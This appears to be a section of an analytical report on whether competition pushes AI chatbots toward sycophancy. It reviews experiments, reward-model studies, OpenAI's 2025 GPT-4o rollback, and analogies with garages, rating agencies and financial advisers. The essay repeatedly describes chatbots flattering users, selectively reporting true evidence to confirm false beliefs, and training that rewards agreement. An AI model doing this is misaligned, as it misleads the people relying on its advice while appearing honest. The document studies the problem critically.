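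Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, reached a gloomier conclusion by simulating users who reason perfectly. In one version of their model, applied to pensions, the fund is unsound but the user starts out undecided. In each round the user gives an opinion, and the more they believe the fund is sound, the more likely they are to say so. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one of them.

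In a simple example, a chatbot has two independent pieces of evidence about an unsound fund, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot picks one at random, so 40% of the time it reports evidence that the fund is sound. A flattering chatbot picks whichever piece supports the user's stated opinion. If the user has said that the fund is sound, the chatbot can find support unless both pieces point to the truth, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. The user therefore hears encouraging evidence 64% of the time, without the chatbot saying anything false.

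Encouraging evidence makes the user more confident that the fund is sound. A more confident user says so more often, which leads the chatbot to give more encouraging evidence. With these numbers, a user who thinks the chatbot is impartial will be 99% sure that an unsound fund is sound after seeing twelve more encouraging facts than discouraging ones.

Chandra and colleagues then let the user know exactly how a flattering chatbot works, except for how often it flatters, which the user had to infer from its answers. The user became certain of something false much less often, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot. When the chatbot could also make things up, moderate flattery was more dangerous than constant flattery, which the user soon detected. A chatbot that only selected among true facts misled these informed users more effectively than one that could make things up, probably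 because its flattery was harder to detect.

Conlon and Schwardmann's users can correct for flattery because they already know roughly how much to expect, but Chandra and colleagues' simulated users have to work that out from the same answers that are misleading them. The simulated users also have nobody else to ask, which overstates the danger for a minister who can consult the treasury. Still, adviser A is close to the kind of flatterer that is hardest to detect, since everything it told the minister was true.

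Experiments suggest that an ordinary chatbot can mislead real people in a similar way. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, gave 557 people a version of a well-known puzzle in which they see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to guess the rule that produced them. The rule was only that all three numbers must be even. Over three rounds, participants stated their guess and a chatbot showed them new sequences. If someone guesses that the numbers go up by two, the sequence 8, 10, 12 seems to confirm the guess, while 2, 8, 14 shows that it is wrong.

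Batista and Griffiths worked out what happens if a chatbot draws its examples from the user's own guess and the user doesn't realise it. Let *p*(*h* | *d*₀) be the probability the user gives to a rule *h* after seeing the first numbers, *d*₀, and let *d*₁ be the chatbot's example. Averaged over the guesses the user might make and the examples the chatbot might show,

*E*[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀).

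Each user sees one example after another that fits their guess, and grows more confident in it. But on average, users get no closer to the truth, because the examples only reflect what they already believed.

In the experiment, 5.9% of people who talked to an ordinary version of GPT-5.1 found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sequences of even numbers. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as a deliberately sycophantic one did. When the researchers told the chatbot to contradict the user's guess, 14.1% found the rule, which was more than with the ordinary chatbot but only about half the rate with random sequences. Unlike the random sequences, the contradicting chatbot's replies still depended on what the user believed.

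The version with random sequences was the most informative, but it may also have been the least enjoyable. Of the people who saw it, 16.1% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose chatbot confirmed their guesses. They may have been frustrated, or there may have been a more ordinary reason, since the task took about five minutes and paid $1.10.

These results are compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's because the two studies made different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot, while Batista and Griffiths compared one with a less biased source of evidence. A slanted adviser can be better than none but worse than an impartial one. A minister who consults adviser A may well make a better decision than one who consults nobody, and still miss the shortfall that adviser B would have reported. The chatbot's role also differed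 between the studies. In the economic decisions it offered facts and arguments that participants may not have thought of, whereas in the puzzle participants depended on it for examples.

Some users deliberately test chatbots for flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied posts from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users described submitting ideas they knew to be bad, pretending to be someone else, and putting the same question to a rival chatbot. A minister's staff could similarly present a pension plan first as the minister's and then as the opposition's, and compare the answers.

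The researchers had searched for posts about flattery, so we can't infer from their findings how many users notice it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people often described an AI that had merely taken their side as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Noticing flattery does not always put people off. Some of the Reddit users dealing with trauma or isolation wanted affirming answers because they found them comforting.

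### Bad news from a machine

People may resent bad news less when it comes from an AI adviser than from a human one. In *Bad News?*, Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022) found that when an offer was worse than expected, customers were more satisfied and more likely to buy if it came from an AI rather than a person. When the offer was better than expected, they responded more positively to a person. This may be partly because people find it hard to suspect a machine of spite. In experiments by John, Blunden and Liu, people disliked the bearer of bad news less if they learned that the messenger meant well.

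But a disappointing offer is much milder bad news than a forecast that your pension plan will fail. Garvey and colleagues also did this work before the release of ChatGPT, and people may react differently to a chatbot that talks like a person. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 801 people read AI-written replies about an imagined dispute, which were presented as coming from either an AI or a human. People rated the replies' quality 0.64 points lower on a seven-point scale when they thought an AI had written them, and were less willing to return. Replies that took the user's side got higher ratings in this experiment too. So AI's advantage in delivering a poor offer may not extend to criticizing someone's conduct.

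Adviser B could also try to soften its forecast by praising the sound parts of the plan. Conlon and Schwardmann found no evidence that supporting arguments made opposing ones more persuasive, but their analysis was only correlational and looked at what people decided, not which chatbot they kept. Praise could still make the minister less likely to cancel the subscription, even if it didn't make the minister act on the forecast.

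### Executives and distant forecasts

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public who took part online for small payments. In a 2025 Harvard Business Review article, José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders described an experiment in which more than 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia one month ahead. Some then discussed their forecasts with colleagues while others consulted ChatGPT, and everyone could revise their forecast afterwards. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts were worse than those of the people who talked to colleagues.

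The executives were evidently overconfident despite their seniority. Flattery is only one possible explanation. ChatGPT may have extrapolated from a recent rise in the share price, and its detailed answers may have impressed people who would have been more cautious among colleagues. The executives also did not choose between a frank adviser and a flattering one, so the experiment provides little evidence of which they would have kept.

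None of these experiments gave anyone a warning about the distant future. The longest forecast was in one of Conlon and Schwardmann's thirty tasks, where people predicted the American stock market three years ahead. They earned nothing for being right, and a fall in the market would not have reflected badly on any plan of theirs. The minister's question has a factual answer, like many of the tasks where people gained nothing from extra flattery. It also concerns the minister's own conduct, like the quarrels people discussed with Cheng and colleagues' chatbots. A closer test would have officials use both a frank and a flattering adviser on a long-term plan of their own for several months, then choose which one to renew.

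## How AI companies respond to what users like

AI companies run A/B tests on their customers, and the results help decide which version of a chatbot everyone gets. Users' tastes also affect a model earlier, during its training. Users' preference for agreement can therefore make the finished chatbot more agreeable, even if nobody at the company wants it to flatter them.

### From ratings to a reward

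Once a language model has learned to predict text, companies train it further to give answers that people like. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. The company uses these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would pick. It then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters preferred answers that agreed with them, the reward model scores such answers higher, and the chatbot learns to agree with users.

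In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found early evidence that raters prefer answers that agree with the user, based on ratings collected by Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose. But raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

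The same researchers tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions, comparing its scores for a flattering answer that argued persuasively for the misconception and an answer that corrected it. A correction without an explanation scored lower than the flattering answer 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher, although it still scored lower 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Training with such a reward model would therefore penalise an adviser that only announced a pension shortfall much more than one that explained it well.

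Later work found that raters prefer agreement less strongly and less uniformly than this might suggest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to score how much the answers in three sets of ratings supported the user's claims. They also separated claims that deserved support from those that did not.

| Ratings | Who chose | Chosen answer more agreeable | Chosen answer less agreeable | Gap | Gap on invalid moral claims |
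|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Paid workers in the role of users | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In most other cases the two answers were equally agreeable. The gap was often largest where the user's claim was valid and agreement was therefore correct. The important exception was Chatbot Arena, where people who made an invalid claim about morals or relationships clearly preferred answers that supported it. The preference for agreement in the Chatbot Arena ratings also grew with the stakes, from a gap of 7.8 points to 16.3, whereas in Anthropic's ratings it shrank.

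Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to a real market, because its voters are ordinary users. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that ratings favour agreement most when the person who asked the question also judges the answer. The table is loosely consistent with this, though the three sets of ratings differ in many other ways. If the conjecture is right, thumbs-up ratings are a risky source of training data, because they always come from the person who asked the question.

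### How training enlarges a small preference

Shapira and colleagues also show mathematically how a slight tilt in the ratings can become a strong habit. Suppose a user wrongly believes that a pension fund is sound. Before this stage of training, the model agrees with probability *p*. Raters who compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one pick the agreeing one with probability *q*. In the simplest case, where all agreeing answers are equally popular and so are all correcting ones, the probability of agreement after training, *p*′, is given by

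*p*′/(1 − *p*′) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (*q*/(1 − *q*))ᵝ.

The exponent β measures how strongly training pushes the model towards high scores instead of keeping it close to where it started. If the model agrees 30% of the time before training and raters pick the agreeing answer 55% of the time, the trained model will agree 54% of the time when β is 5 and 76% when β is 10. If raters pick the agreeing answer only 45% of the time, it will agree 14% of the time when β is 5.

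The effect of training also depends on how often the model agreed with the false belief beforehand. A model that agreed only 1% of the time will still agree less than 3% of the time when β is 5. Training therefore does the least damage on questions where the model already gives the right answer almost every time, which is not the case for forecasts twenty years ahead.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They added a wrong belief to factual quiz questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot produce several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, agreement with the mistake rose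 on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the rest.

So optimising for the ratings made the answers to most of these questions more truthful. That may be why Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy rose during Claude 2's training while others did not. Their models were also sycophantic before they were optimised for ratings, so ratings cannot be the only cause.

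Shapira and colleagues propose correcting this by subtracting a penalty from the score whenever an answer endorses a false belief. That requires someone to know the belief is false, which is easy with a quiz and much harder with a pension forecast. Companies can also replace human raters with AI judges, but the judges need instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using judges told to emphasise values like empathy and supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than a model whose judges were told to play those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect; values picked at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

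### The update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

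The new version did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not specifically flag sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch checks did not test for it. OpenAI released the version because of the good test results, despite the testers' unease.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday the company had decided that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the flattery. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help where flattery disappoints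 people within a few months, but it may not help where the consequences take longer to appear. For example, a minister who received flattering advice about a pension fund could remain satisfied with it if they left office before the fund ran short.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times. Their article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reports that the company tested several candidates for the April update and chose one known internally as HH. According to four employees, users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure for the product team. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH validated users too readily and tried too hard to keep conversations going, but OpenAI launched it anyway.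 Staff who later investigated the cause concluded that the training had given too much weight to conversations that users had liked.

This update is the clearest evidence that companies shape their AI to suit users' taste for agreement. Users' approval helped train the model and helped it win the A/B test, and the company then gave that approval more weight than the objections of the people responsible for spotting problems. But this was one update at one company, and we can't be sure that flattery brought users back, because HH also scored well on tests of intelligence and the update changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations. Conlon and Schwardmann, who changed only the amount of flattery, found no sign that more of it made people want to return.

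### What the rollback shows

One could argue that the market worked, because users complained and OpenAI reversed the ChatGPT update in less than a week. Fortune (2025) reported a large number of complaints on social media. One user had jokingly asked ChatGPT about opening a café that served soggy cereal, and it answered that the idea had potential. Fortune's reporter had enjoyed being told that an outline was "absolutely pivotal", but began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever call an idea second-rate.

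Within two days, the public noticed a problem that the A/B test had not revealed. Someone in an A/B test sees only their own conversations, where the praise may seem deserved, but once thousands of people post their answers, anyone can see that the chatbot praises everybody. The two groups also differed, since the A/B test measured the average user's response, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the people who hated HH as OpenAI's most vocal users. OpenAI withdrew HH too soon to learn whether the average user would have tired of it.

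User complaints can correct an AI company quickly if the fault is conspicuous and people have a reason to share it. For example, people might share an AI's praise for a soggy cereal café because it is funny. They are less likely to post a sensible-looking AI-written page about a pension bill that omits the bill's effects in its twentieth year.

OpenAI's next step supports this distinction. It went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Altman, the company's chief executive, had said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included GG. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. The complaints led OpenAI to withdraw the most sycophantic version, but hundreds of millions of people were left with one that was still sycophantic, though less so.

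### GPT-5 and the users who missed GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered much less. On a fixed set of test messages, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model, according to OpenAI's system card, the safety report it published with the model. In early measurements of real conversations, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

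OpenAI's decision to make GPT-5 more candid is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that competition only ever pushes companies towards more flattery. But OpenAI had just embarrassed itself in public, and GPT-5 was also more capable, so the company may not have expected to lose any users through candour.

Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold. Within days Altman agreed to keep GPT-4o available to paying customers. OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer, with small touches such as "Good question", and said that its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on the company's developer forum, quotes the announcement and objects that the pleasantries were appearing where nobody wanted them.

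A company can make an adviser warmer without making it less honest, but it has to train for both. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and others in which training language models to be warm made them less accurate and more sycophantic. OpenAI may have avoided this, but the only evidence we have is from its own tests.

In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he told staff the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The memo is direct evidence of the pressure that the market argument assumes. It is not evidence that OpenAI pursued the goal through flattery, since better answers or a faster app could also increase daily use.

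OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o in February 2026. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day by then, and that feedback from its admirers had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 (OpenAI, 2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that 0.1% could mean about 100,000 people. Some of them were trying to train their own copies of the model.

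The figure understates how many people liked GPT-4o's manner, because only paying customers could still choose it and the newer models had adopted some of its warmth. Some of its admirers valued it for creative work rather than flattery. Even so, OpenAI changed its product for a very small share of customers who complained loudly. The same may be true of the people who complained about flattery in April.

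### What has changed in 2026

OpenAI now adjusts ChatGPT's manner every few weeks. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the company made the default personality more conversational in January 2026 and more measured in February. In March it cut back on teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which were presumably meant to keep people talking, so not every change serves engagement. Another update that month made answers more accurate and removed "unnecessary" caveats. Most users will be glad of that, but adviser A's only hint of trouble in the pension plan was one sentence about demographic uncertainty, which a busy reader might well call an unnecessary caveat.

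Anthropic has also reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than the earlier Claude Opus 4.1, according to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), an online fact-check of the companies' announcements. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an Anthropic study of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The company's classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

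Researchers outside the companies are less sure that things are improving. Vladimir Gubailovsky's *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more* describes a Stanford study of how the known weaknesses of language models have changed over the years. Almost half disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invent references. Three weaknesses grew worse, including the tendency to agree with the user. Conlon and Schwardmann's scan of 102 models, however, found no rising trend. The result probably depends on which kind of sycophancy a researcher measures. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) reports a study from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M in which chatbots that rejected an obvious falsehood at first often gave in after a few rounds of insistence. The university added that companies had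 made substantial changes since then.

Memory may be undoing some of the progress. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points on average across 14 models. This was the largest effect they found from anything a company does after training. OpenAI had also noticed in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect. A stored record of the minister's election promises can make an AI adviser's advice more relevant, but it also indicates which conclusions the minister would not welcome.

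### Rules and tests

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should behave, including rules against flattery. Such rules did not prevent the April update, which OpenAI released when its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. But critics can hold a company to a published rule, and employees can cite it in internal arguments instead of relying on taste.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. If it keeps the promise, this is the most important change, because a few testers could block a model that millions of users like. Anthropic had already developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of another model, o4-mini, because its automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. The problem was apparently not flattery,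 but the withdrawal shows that the company sometimes acts on problems that its own monitoring finds.

A company that writes its own test for flattery also decides what counts as passing. Training a model to pass that test may remove obvious flattery but leave subtler kinds. Chandra and colleagues' simulations suggest that one subtle kind, selecting among true facts, can mislead informed users more than inventing facts does. Georgetown Law (2025) has proposed independent audits and public disclosure, which would make it harder for a company to grade itself leniently.

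Lawsuits are another source of pressure. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had written to its board. The company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and says this reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. In the wrongful-death cases, the harm came soon, and families could point to the conversations they blamed for it. Future pensioners would find it much harder to sue over a forecast an adviser never mentioned.

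### Customers who check the answers

Honesty also attracts customers. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 listed less sycophancy and fewer false statements among the model's main advances, presumably because the company thought customers cared about them. In June 2025 it offered paying customers o3-pro, a slower model for questions where reliability mattered more than speed. Expert reviewers preferred it to the faster version in every category OpenAI tested. Yet in January 2026 the company cut the time another model spent thinking, because users liked faster answers.

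Businesses that can check the results have the best reason to pay for accuracy. A programmer finds out within minutes whether code runs, so a coding assistant that praised broken code would soon lose its customers. These buyers matter a great deal to AI companies. In 2025, Anthropic said businesses provided about 80% of its revenue.

Programmers who check an AI's work may also make its advice franker for people who never check it, such as a government minister. Companies generally build their business and consumer products on the same models, and a fact-check of their announcements found that Anthropic and OpenAI had both given their improvements on sycophancy to all users.

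I would not count on business demand for accuracy to make AI candid about a person's pension forecast. Businesses check the output they can verify, and a model can learn to be strict about code while staying gentle about someone's plans. AI companies can also give each group of users what it likes. Since late 2025, ChatGPT users have been able to choose between personalities that include "candid" and "friendly". These settings mostly affect tone, but a user who finds the warnings tiresome can choose a more soothing manner without switching to another company.

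### Governments that specify the answers

An AI company gains little from one minister's subscription, but it has reason to please a national government, which can also write what it wants into a contract.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The models must be truthful on factual questions and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. They must also be ideologically neutral, which means developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into their contracts. Its guidance relied largely on vendors to document how their models work.

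Supporters argue the government should not spend public money on biased advice. They point to Google's image generator, which in 2024 drew America's founders as people of various races until the company suspended the feature and apologised. The order applies only to what agencies buy, and it says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. Supporters also see the order as a correction, because guidance under President Biden had told agencies to check AI systems for discriminatory effects.

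Critics reply that the order itself is not neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, so the government is deciding which views count as bias. A company that could lose a large contract over a vague standard may avoid anything officials might dislike. If it doesn't want to maintain a separate model for the government, its other users will get the same cautious answers.

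The order's wording helps with the pension forecast, because a contract that demands truthful answers and honest uncertainty would give the company behind adviser B a good defence when the minister's office complained. But the customer decides whether the adviser has met the standard. Nine days after signing the order, Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics over job figures that he called rigged. An official who sees unwelcome figures as biased could see an unwelcome forecast the same way. A later government of the left could also keep the two principles and draw up a different list of dogmas.

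## Markets where the client pays for the verdict

A minister who decides whether an AI adviser has been truthful, and can cancel its contract, is in much the same position as a company that hires its own auditor. Car owners likewise pay garages to test their exhaust fumes, and companies pay agencies to rate their debts. Competition has made the assessors more lenient in some of these markets and more accurate in others.

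### Garages that compete to pass cars

In New York State, private garages carry out the emissions test that every car must pass. The state fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages cannot compete on price but can attract customers by passing their cars.

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests from 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. They compared garages with more or fewer rivals within 0.2 miles, controlling for each car's model, age and mileage. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year, which matters to the garage because an owner can easily spend $2,000 a year on servicing and repairs. Failing a car may bring in some repair work immediately, but the owner can take the car elsewhere.

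On average, each additional rival led a garage to pass roughly one in a hundred of the cars that should have failed. The first rival had about three times that effect, and further rivals added a little until there were five or six.

Other results suggest that pass rates are higher in busy areas because garages compete for customers, and not just because the mechanics there are better. Some garages test only the vehicles of their own police force, university or electricity company, and these were no more lenient when other garages were nearby. Having rivals nearby also made no clear difference to the results of luxury cars, whose owners rarely switch garages. Competition mattered most where cheating was easiest. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the memory of the car's computer, which the test rules make easier for model years before 2001. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of those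 cars by a quarter of a percentage point, but made almost no difference for newer cars.

New garages responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established garages did, although new garages with no rival nearby were slightly stricter than established ones. A new AI company trying to take customers from ChatGPT might face similar pressure, especially if most companies charge about the same monthly fee. But AI companies can also compete by building more capable models, while a passing certificate is worth the same from any garage.

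A more important limit of the comparison is that a car owner who wants a lenient test doesn't need to believe the car is clean, and may know it isn't. The evidence from garages therefore applies mainly to a minister who wants a favourable report to show the finance committee, and has little bearing on one who enjoys believing in the pension plan.

### A third agency for credit ratings

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay, from AAA down to D for default. Companies that issue bonds pay for the ratings, and investors read them for free. Until the early 1970s investors paid, but cheap photocopying made it hard to stop subscribers from sharing the ratings with others.

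Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the credit rating business for decades. Then Fitch, a smaller agency, increased its share of bond ratings in the typical industry from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, and Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to study how Moody's and Standard & Poor's responded.

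Where Fitch gained market share, the older agencies gave higher ratings. A rise of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share (one standard deviation) was associated with a one-step upgrade for about one company in five. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself at other times, the figure fell to about one in nine and the evidence became weaker. Ratings also matched bond prices less closely where Fitch's share rose.

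The ratings also became worse at predicting defaults. Where Fitch's share was low, companies that Standard & Poor's had rated as junk (below a certain grade) were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it had rated more highly, compared with only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch's share was high.

Becker and Milbourn's preferred explanation is that an agency protects its reputation only if it expects good profits from it later. Suppose an agency can earn an extra $10 million by inflating its ratings, with a 10% chance that investors find out and it loses all its future profits. If those profits are worth $150 million, inflating ratings costs $15 million on average, which is more than the agency gains. If a third agency enters the market and cuts those profits to $80 million, the average cost falls to $8 million and inflating ratings becomes worthwhile. Slow feedback also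 makes it more attractive, because investors are less likely to find out or take longer to do so. But competition can also discourage inflated ratings, since customers can punish a bad agency only if they have another to go to.

This evidence is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the same market and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after accounting for unobserved differences between industries. Studies of other ratings are mixed. According to *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, Standard & Poor's and Moody's gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a fourth agency, DBRS, did. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of insurance companies in which the arrival of a second rating agency made ratings more informative, perhaps because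 sound insurers were willing to pay for a grade that weaker ones could not get.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business to lose.

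Investors do not always want accurate ratings. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes Moody's chief executive as saying that ratings quality has "surprisingly few friends". Issuers want high ratings, and investors who already own a bond do not want to see it downgraded. A minister who has already announced a pension plan may similarly not want an adviser to find fault with it.

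### When analysts disappear

Stock analysts forecast companies' earnings. Most work for brokers that want those companies to hire them when selling new shares, so the analysts have a reason to be optimistic. But the investors who use the forecasts want them to be accurate, and they pay for them indirectly by trading through the broker.

More analysts may cover a company because it is doing well, so simple comparisons between heavily and lightly covered companies are misleading. Hong and Kacperczyk (2010), in *Competition and Bias*, avoided this problem by studying 15 mergers between brokers from 1980 to 2005. If both brokers had an analyst covering the same oil company, for example, the merged firm usually needed only one. The oil company then lost an analyst for reasons unrelated to its own performance. Hong and Kacperczyk compared 948 stocks that both merging brokers had covered with similar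 stocks unaffected by the merger, a year before and a year after each merger.

Before the mergers, analysts overestimated earnings by about 2.8% of the share price on average, or $2.80 on a $100 share. When a stock lost one analyst, that error grew by about 13 cents. The estimate is imprecise, but analysts at other brokers, who had no part in the merger, became more optimistic by nearly as much. So the change was not just due to which analyst kept the job.

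The effect was much larger for stocks that few analysts covered. Losing one analyst added 78 cents where five or fewer had covered the stock, 17 cents where six to twenty had, and about 3 cents where more than twenty had, though that last figure could be chance.

One independent analyst can make the rest more honest. In October 2007 Meredith Whitney, then little known, warned that Citigroup was in serious trouble because of its mortgage investments. More than twenty analysts covered the bank, but few had said anything similar. After her report they began to publish the same bad news, and Whitney became famous enough to start her own advisory firm. A company that wants to keep bad news quiet has to keep every analyst happy, which becomes harder as their number grows. An analyst also gains most from publishing bad news when all the others have stayed silent.

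That is encouraging for adviser B, but Whitney's report was public, so her rivals could not keep ignoring the problem once their own clients had read about it. If B tells only the minister's office that the pension fund will run out, adviser A faces no such pressure.

Lehmer, Lourie and Shanthikumar (2019), in *Broker Trading Volume*, found that brokers handled more trading when their analysts' forecasts were more optimistic, and also when they were more accurate. Competition seems to reduce analysts' bias toward optimism without removing it.

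### Clients who were already right

Financial advisers, like AI advisers, mainly tell clients what to do, whereas garages and rating agencies give verdicts. In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) trained people to pose as clients with different portfolios and sent them to real advisers.

Some of the portfolios reflected mistakes that were profitable for the advisers. One belonged to a client who chased whatever had recently gone up, which leads to frequent trading. Other portfolios were bad for the advisers' income. One of these held a large amount of stock in the client's employer, which is risky, and another held well-diversified index funds with very low fees, which many economists would recommend. An adviser who cared only about the client would have corrected the first two clients and congratulated the third.

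The advisers generally failed to correct their clients' mistakes and often reinforced those that were good for business. They encouraged clients who chased returns. They also pushed expensive, actively managed funds, even on clients who already had a good, cheap portfolio.

These advisers supported a client's bad idea when it would bring in fees and argued against a good one when it would not. How an adviser is paid affects whether it tells clients what they want to hear. An AI company that relies on subscriptions has a reason to keep users pleased. One that earned commissions on the products it recommended would also have a reason to talk users out of sensible plans.

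These clients have reason to be careful because they bear the losses themselves, but a bad portfolio may take years to look bad, and even then they can blame the market. In a statement to Congress, Schoar said that when many customers know little about finance, honest advisers may struggle to compete with those who make exaggerated claims.

### Who pays, who loses and how soon it shows

| Market | Who pays | Who or what gets the verdict | Who loses from a lenient verdict | When the error shows |
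|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | Car owner | The owner's car | People who breathe the fumes | Almost never, for a single car |
| Credit ratings | Company that borrows | The same company | Investors | Often after years |
| Earnings forecasts | Investors, indirectly | A company they may invest in | Investors | Within about a year |
| Financial advice | Client, mostly through fees | The client's savings plan | Client | After years, and mixed with luck |

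Competition seems to favour leniency when the party being judged pays for the judgement, someone else is harmed by errors, and those errors take a long time to appear. Earnings forecasts differ from emissions tests on all three points, and competition among forecasters favours accuracy. Becker and Milbourn give a similar explanation for why their findings differ from Hong and Kacperczyk's. They point out that companies do not directly pay the analysts who cover them, and that many bonds are first rated ten or twenty years before they mature.

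However, these markets differ in several ways, so we cannot tell from them how much each condition matters. The insurers show that people who pay to be judged sometimes want a strict verdict. The mistakes in financial advice suggest that making the payer bear the loss is not enough if the loss comes late.

Competition tends to give customers more of what they want, so it should deter misconduct that customers dislike. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) reports that competition did deter corporate misconduct. Companies did worse in their markets after misbehaving, but this effect was significant only where they faced competitive pressure. In vehicle emissions testing, the owner of a dirty car wants the misconduct, so competition would tend to encourage it.

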